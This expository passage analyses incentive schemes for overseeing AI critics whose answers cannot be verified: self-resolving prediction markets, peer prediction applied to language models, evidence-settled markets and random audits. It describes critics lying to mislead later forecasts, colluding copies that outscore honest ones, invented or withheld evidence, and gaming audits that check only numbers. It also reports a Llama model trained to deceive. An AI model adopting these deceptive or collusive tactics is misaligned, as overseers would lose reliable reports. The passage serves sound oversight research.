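**payment = *b* × *r* × ln(new ÷ old probability of "yes") + *b* × (1 − *r*) × ln(new ÷ old probability of "no")**

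This is the average of what the critic would earn if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no", weighted by the last forecast. The intermediate terms still cancel, and the total still can't exceed $69.31. The last critic needs a flat fee instead, because its own forecast would otherwise determine its score. If the forecast stood at 90 percent, a last critic without a flat fee could earn about $222 by moving it to 1 percent.

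Suppose every critic expects the others to report 90 percent regardless of their evidence. The first critic earns $36.81 for moving the forecast there, and the next ones earn nothing for leaving it unchanged. A critic with good evidence for 30 percent would lose $79.42 by reporting it. Agreement on 90 percent is therefore an equilibrium, because no critic can gain by reporting something else. So is agreement on 10 percent or any other number. The same happens with written answers if the engineer scores each version by its similarity to the final one.

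### Settling by a better-informed forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which honesty is also an equilibrium. It works like this:

1. Critics arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, has some information of its own, and makes one forecast.
2. After every forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
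3. The last forecast determines the payments, by the formula above.
4. The last *k* critics get a flat fee instead.

The last critic has seen every earlier forecast, so it usually has more information than the critics it is used to judge. If a critic puts the probability at 70 percent, its best guess of a better-informed critic's forecast is also 70 percent, because it can't know in advance whether the extra information will raise or lower the forecast. So if the last critic is honest, predicting its forecast amounts to predicting the truth.

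Suppose each critic can run its own test of the engineer's question that is right 80 percent of the time. The market closes after five critics. To keep the example short, only the last two get the flat $5 fee. The last two columns show what each critic would have earned in an ordinary market where the truth eventually became known.

| Critic | Test result | New forecast | Payment | If the truth were "yes" | If the truth were "no" |
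|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80.0% | $44.87 | $47.00 | −$91.63 |
| 2 | Yes | 94.1% | $14.12 | $16.25 | −$122.38 |
| 3 | No | 80.0% | −$14.12 | −$16.25 | $122.38 |
| 4 | Yes | 94.1% | $5.00 | $16.25 | −$122.38 |
| 5 | Yes | 98.5% | $5.00 | $4.51 | −$134.12 |

The first three critics' payments are close to what they would be if the truth were "yes", which it very probably is. But if the truth is "no", only critic 3's test was right, and critic 3 loses $14.12 instead of earning $122.38.

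### Misleading the critic at the end

A critic can also influence the forecast that will determine its payment. In an example adapted from Srinivasan and colleagues, the first critic searches a year of complaint letters. There is a one-in-fifty chance that the letters contain near-proof that the new code drove customers away, which would justify a forecast of 99 percent. If the critic finds nothing, its belief falls from 50 to 49 percent.

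Suppose the first critic finds nothing but reports 99 percent anyway. The later critics believe the report and combine it with their own tests, which are again right 80 percent of the time. An honest report would earn the first critic an average of 2 cents.

| Later tests | Average last forecast | Average payment for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | $58.71 |
| 3 | 89% | $15.86 |
| 5 | 76% | −$42.51 |
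| 10 | 58% | −$126.12 |

With few later tests, the lie still distorts the last forecast, and the critic earns money for agreeing with it. With five or more, the other evidence outweighs the lie often enough to make lying unprofitable. Srinivasan and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far a critic can shift the last forecast in this way, and here that limit shrinks by 20 percent with every later test. This is why the last *k* critics get a flat fee. The last forecast then determines payments only for critics with at least *k* others after them.

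The main theorem is that if *k* is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which all critics report honestly and believe one another. In the approximate version, no critic can gain more than a small amount by lying, and the overseer chooses that amount. Srinivasan and colleagues also give a formula for a *k* at which critics should gain nothing by lying. For tests that are right 80 percent of the time, the formula gives *k* = 6.

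That stronger promise seems to fail when the forecast is already close to certainty, because six more tests barely move it. Suppose the forecast is 99.99 percent and a critic's test result is "yes". By direct calculation, the critic expects to earn 0.4 cents for reporting it honestly and 1.5 cents for falsely reporting "no". The sums are tiny, so the approximate version is safer to rely on.

The proof also depends on these assumptions:

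- Critics care only about their average payment, reason perfectly about probabilities, and know this about one another.
- They start with the same beliefs about the question and about how reliable everyone's information is, and they all know this.
- Different information always leads to different forecasts, so later critics can work out what an earlier one knew.
- The critics make their errors independently of one another.
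- Every critic's information is at least slightly useful, and nobody's is conclusive.

Researchers usually make all of these assumptions about prediction markets except the last. But in an ordinary market, traders eventually learn the truth and can discover a mistake they all shared.

Honesty isn't the only equilibrium, either. Agreeing on a fixed answer is still one, but critics after the first earn only the flat fees from it. Critics would therefore prefer the honest equilibrium, unless finding information costs more than it earns. They could also all swap "yes" and "no", which pays exactly as much as honesty. Srinivasan and colleagues think critics are extremely unlikely to coordinate on this.

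An overseer who wanted to pay sooner could judge each forecast by the one made, say, six steps later. But the payments would no longer telescope, because the overseer would judge each critic by a different forecast. Critics could alternate between forecasts of 1 and 99 percent and earn $450 each, with no cap on the total.

### Manipulators and conventions

Manipulation is easier when the truth is never revealed. McCluskey (2024), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, considers a simpler market that pays traders according to its own price at some point. A trader can push the price in the direction it wants, and the others have no reliable reward for pushing it back. McCluskey sees ending the market at random as an important improvement. If *M* of *N* traders manipulate the forecast in the same direction, the chance that one of them determines the payments is only *M* ÷ *N*.

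Even so, a few manipulators can distort honest critics' reports. Suppose one critic in ten always reports 99 percent, and an honest critic believes the probability is 30 percent. The honest critic expects the last forecast to average about 37 percent, so it earns more by reporting 37. A manipulator that comes last receives the flat fee, so lying doesn't reduce its pay.

The overseer can average several of the last forecasts so that each one matters less. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest placing *k* trusted participants at the end. If those participants are honest, the critic just before them does best by being honest, and so does the one before that. This is probably the strongest defence, but the overseer needs reviewers who are trustworthy and have information of their own.

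McCluskey thinks it is reasonable to assume that traders are honest if there is at least a small chance that the truth will settle the market. The assumption is less reasonable if traders are certain it never will. If nobody expects later traders to know more than earlier ones, McCluskey expects such a market to be pointless.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams looked at how people behave in markets that settle by their own closing price. They worried that trading would resemble the beauty contest described by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which everyone tries to guess what average opinion will expect average opinion to be. But they were also optimistic, because traders need something to coordinate on, and the question itself is the only thing they can be sure everyone has noticed. A convention of simply answering it may therefore develop.

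To test this, they recruited four students in Britain and two professionals in Australia. The participants traded in markets that were identical except that outside events settled half of them and the market itself settled the rest. Trading was very similar in both kinds, but Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say the experiment was too small for statistical conclusions. In a follow-up, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) found that matched markets moved together significantly more than randomly paired ones, and that the two kinds of market were about equally accurate on average.

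This is encouraging evidence about people, but AI critics in training may play the same game many thousands of times. If they earn more by agreeing on something other than the question, they can learn that convention through training without anyone suggesting it. The experiments also didn't test the design with random closing and flat fees. Srinivasan and colleagues call such a test the most important next step.

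### Paying for answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction is a family of methods that pay people for reports according to how those reports relate to what others say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert has just read receives:

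**score = ln(probability of the other answer after reading this one) − ln(probability before)**

If reading one model's answer raises the estimated probability of another model's answer from 1 to 4 percent, the score is 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 0.5 percent, the score is −0.69. The score again rewards improving a forecast, but the forecast is of another model's answer instead of the truth. The idea is that better answers are better predictors, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who got it wrong can't easily guess the solution.

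If all the models share the same starting beliefs, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided there are many models and experts and their beliefs all come from the same distribution.

In one experiment, researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Retraining with an ordinary judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

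Larger experts did not give better results. The next table shows the correlation between the scores and the correctness of individual answers, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, though correlations with a right-or-wrong result tend to be low.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
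| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies heavily on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer harms its prediction more. An overseer would need some questions with known answers to find out which expert works, as they recommend.

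The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method worked best in mathematics, where an overseer may need it least because she can often check answers in other ways.

### When critics share an error

In the theorem, a model is honest if it reports its own answer. If ten copies of a model have the same misconception, each is honest when it repeats the mistake, and each copy's answer helps predict the others'. Peer prediction can therefore reward the mistake.

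Qiu and colleagues ran a related test in which they told each of four copies of a Llama model to be either honest or deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored better when there were two or three of them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies mostly still scored better, though the results were mixed when three copies were deceptive. The theorems cover only a model that deceives alone, not a group that colludes. A shared misconception may be harder to catch than these instructed lies, because there may be no copy that gives the right answer.

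The self-resolving market has the same weakness, because it treats every critic's information as independent. Suppose each copy is normally right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, but on one question in ten they all share a misconception and give the same wrong answer. The table shows how likely a yes-or-no answer is to be right when all the copies agree on it.

| Copies that agree | If errors were independent | With the shared misconception |
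|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 81% |
| 7 | 99.99% | 65% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 9% |

Past a certain point, more agreement among critics is a bad sign. Twenty independent critics that are each right 80 percent of the time would rarely all agree, so complete agreement suggests that they share a misconception. A market designed for independent critics would settle at almost 100 percent confidence in their shared answer and pay the critics as if they were right.

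It would also punish a critic that noticed the problem. Suppose two copies have raised the forecast to 94.1 percent, and a critic based on a different model recognises the misconception and lowers the forecast to 30 percent. More copies then raise it to 99.99 percent, and the market closes. The dissenting critic loses about $114, but would have earned about $248 if the true answer had settled the market.

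Critics from different developers, with different training data and access to different evidence, are less likely to make the same mistakes. Qiu and colleagues used models from several families in some tests, and the method still worked best with weak experts. But different models may have learned the same false claim from the same websites. To find out how often critics are wrong on the same questions, the overseer needs questions whose answers she knows.

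### Settling by the collected evidence

Hossain and colleagues propose settling a market by the evidence that participants submit. As in the version that waits for an outside event, each good item of evidence lowers *b* and earns its contributor money. The payment is largest when the forecast is most uncertain. An item that earns $6.93 when the forecast is 50 percent earns about $1.99 on average when the forecast is 95 percent.

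Suppose the question is which of two versions of the refund code, A or B, handles orders better. Each item of evidence is an order together with the correct refund. The market closes once it has 100 items. If A handles 80 of them correctly and B handles 60, a lottery picks the winner with these odds:

**odds of A against B = e^((0.80 − 0.60) ÷ temperature)**

The temperature is a number the overseer chooses, and a higher one makes the lottery more even. She needs the lottery because a critic that has bet on A may want to withhold orders that A gets wrong. Hossain and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far withholding can shift a critic's own forecast of the winner. The limit is lower if the critic holds a small share of the evidence or the temperature is high. Here is the trade-off for a critic that holds ten of the 100 items:

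| Temperature | Chance that A wins | Most that withholding could shift the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 50 points |
| 1 | 55% | 5 points |
| 10 | 50.5% | 0.5 points |

At a high temperature, submitting all the evidence and an honest forecast is very nearly the best strategy, but the market's winner is almost random. Hossain and colleagues reply that the overseer can ignore the winner and look at the evidence, which favours A by 80 to 60. She then learns little from the forecasts about which version is better, and is mainly paying for a set of test cases.

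The theorem covers only critics that withhold real evidence, and it assumes that something else has already filtered out false, irrelevant and duplicate evidence. Suppose a critic that has bet on B invents ten orders that only B appears to handle correctly. If the other 90 items are like the original ones, A now gets 72 of the 100 right and B gets 64. At a temperature of 0.1, A's chance of winning falls from 88 to 69 percent. A critic can also invent as many items as the market has room for, whereas it can withhold only what it has.

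Hossain and colleagues leave the filtering to a language model judge, which accepts or rejects each item and gives its reasons. For a limited time, participants can stake money to bid for the right to challenge the decision, and the winning bidder writes a counterargument. The judge then decides again. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back plus a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses the stake.

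Peer prediction was rejected for this task because the reviewers may also be traders. A reviewer that has bet on B would want to approve only evidence for B. A reviewer that plans to trade later might reject everything, because accepted evidence lowers *b* and leaves less to earn.

With stakes, a challenger earns money by correctly predicting that the judge will reverse itself. If the stake is $50 and the reward is $10, a challenge is worthwhile only when the chance of a reversal is above 83 percent. If the judge has a blind spot that no argument will change, even a critic with proof of the error would lose $50 by challenging it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a single point of failure. The settlement still depends on an opinion, much as it does when the overseer scores answers by her own opinion.

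The design suits questions about refund code or language models, because anyone can rerun the test cases. It suits the question about lost customers less well, because the lottery counts every accepted item equally, so ten vague complaint letters could outweigh one detailed record of why customers left.

### Checking a random few

An overseer who can check only some questions can still pay critics based on the truth. If she randomly picks which questions to check after the critics have answered, and scales up the payments as with random audits, critics have the same reason to improve every answer as if she checked them all. This holds even if nobody ever learns the truth about the unchecked answers.

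The guarantee holds only if every question has some chance of being checked, or if critics can't tell which questions have none. Suppose a summary of research papers makes 1,000 claims, 400 about numbers and 600 about causes. Careful work costs a critic $1 per claim and raises the score by $5 on average. The overseer can check 100 claims. The table compares two ways of choosing them. Both scale up payments to make up for the unchecked claims in the group she draws from.

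| Critic's strategy | Profit if she samples all claims | Profit if she samples only numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Careful with every claim | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Careful only with numbers | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Careless throughout | $0 | $0 |

If the person checking the answer can check only numbers, a critic earns more by neglecting the claims about causes. The critic doesn't need to know which numbers she will check, because it can see which claims are about numbers.

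The person paying the critics could use the last forecast to settle the questions she can't check, and the truth to settle the rest. If critics can't tell which questions will be checked, even a few checks can disrupt an agreement on a false answer. Suppose all the critics believe 30 percent but expect one another to report 90, and there is a 10 percent chance that the truth will settle the question. The best report is then 84 percent, the weighted average of 30 and 90. But if everyone reports 84, the best report falls to about 79, and it keeps falling toward 30 percent, the only stable forecast.

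The incentive to abandon the false answer is weak, however. The first critic to move from 90 to 84 percent earns only $1.72 on average, so a modest bribe could outweigh it. The argument also depends on the critics knowing better than they report. If they share a misconception, they will report it sincerely, and they can learn otherwise only by losing repeatedly on checked questions.

The questions that the overseer can check usually differ from those she can't. The checkable ones may be shorter, more numerical or quicker to settle. A critic may learn skills from them that don't transfer to the others, even if it isn't trying to exploit the difference. The payment rule doesn't guarantee that the skills will transfer, and the overseer can find out only by obtaining answers to some of the questions she can't normally check.

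She can sometimes arrange this in advance. The next time the company changes its refund code, it could leave a randomly chosen 5 percent of customers on the old version. A year later, comparing the share of customers who left each group would show roughly how many the change had driven away or kept.
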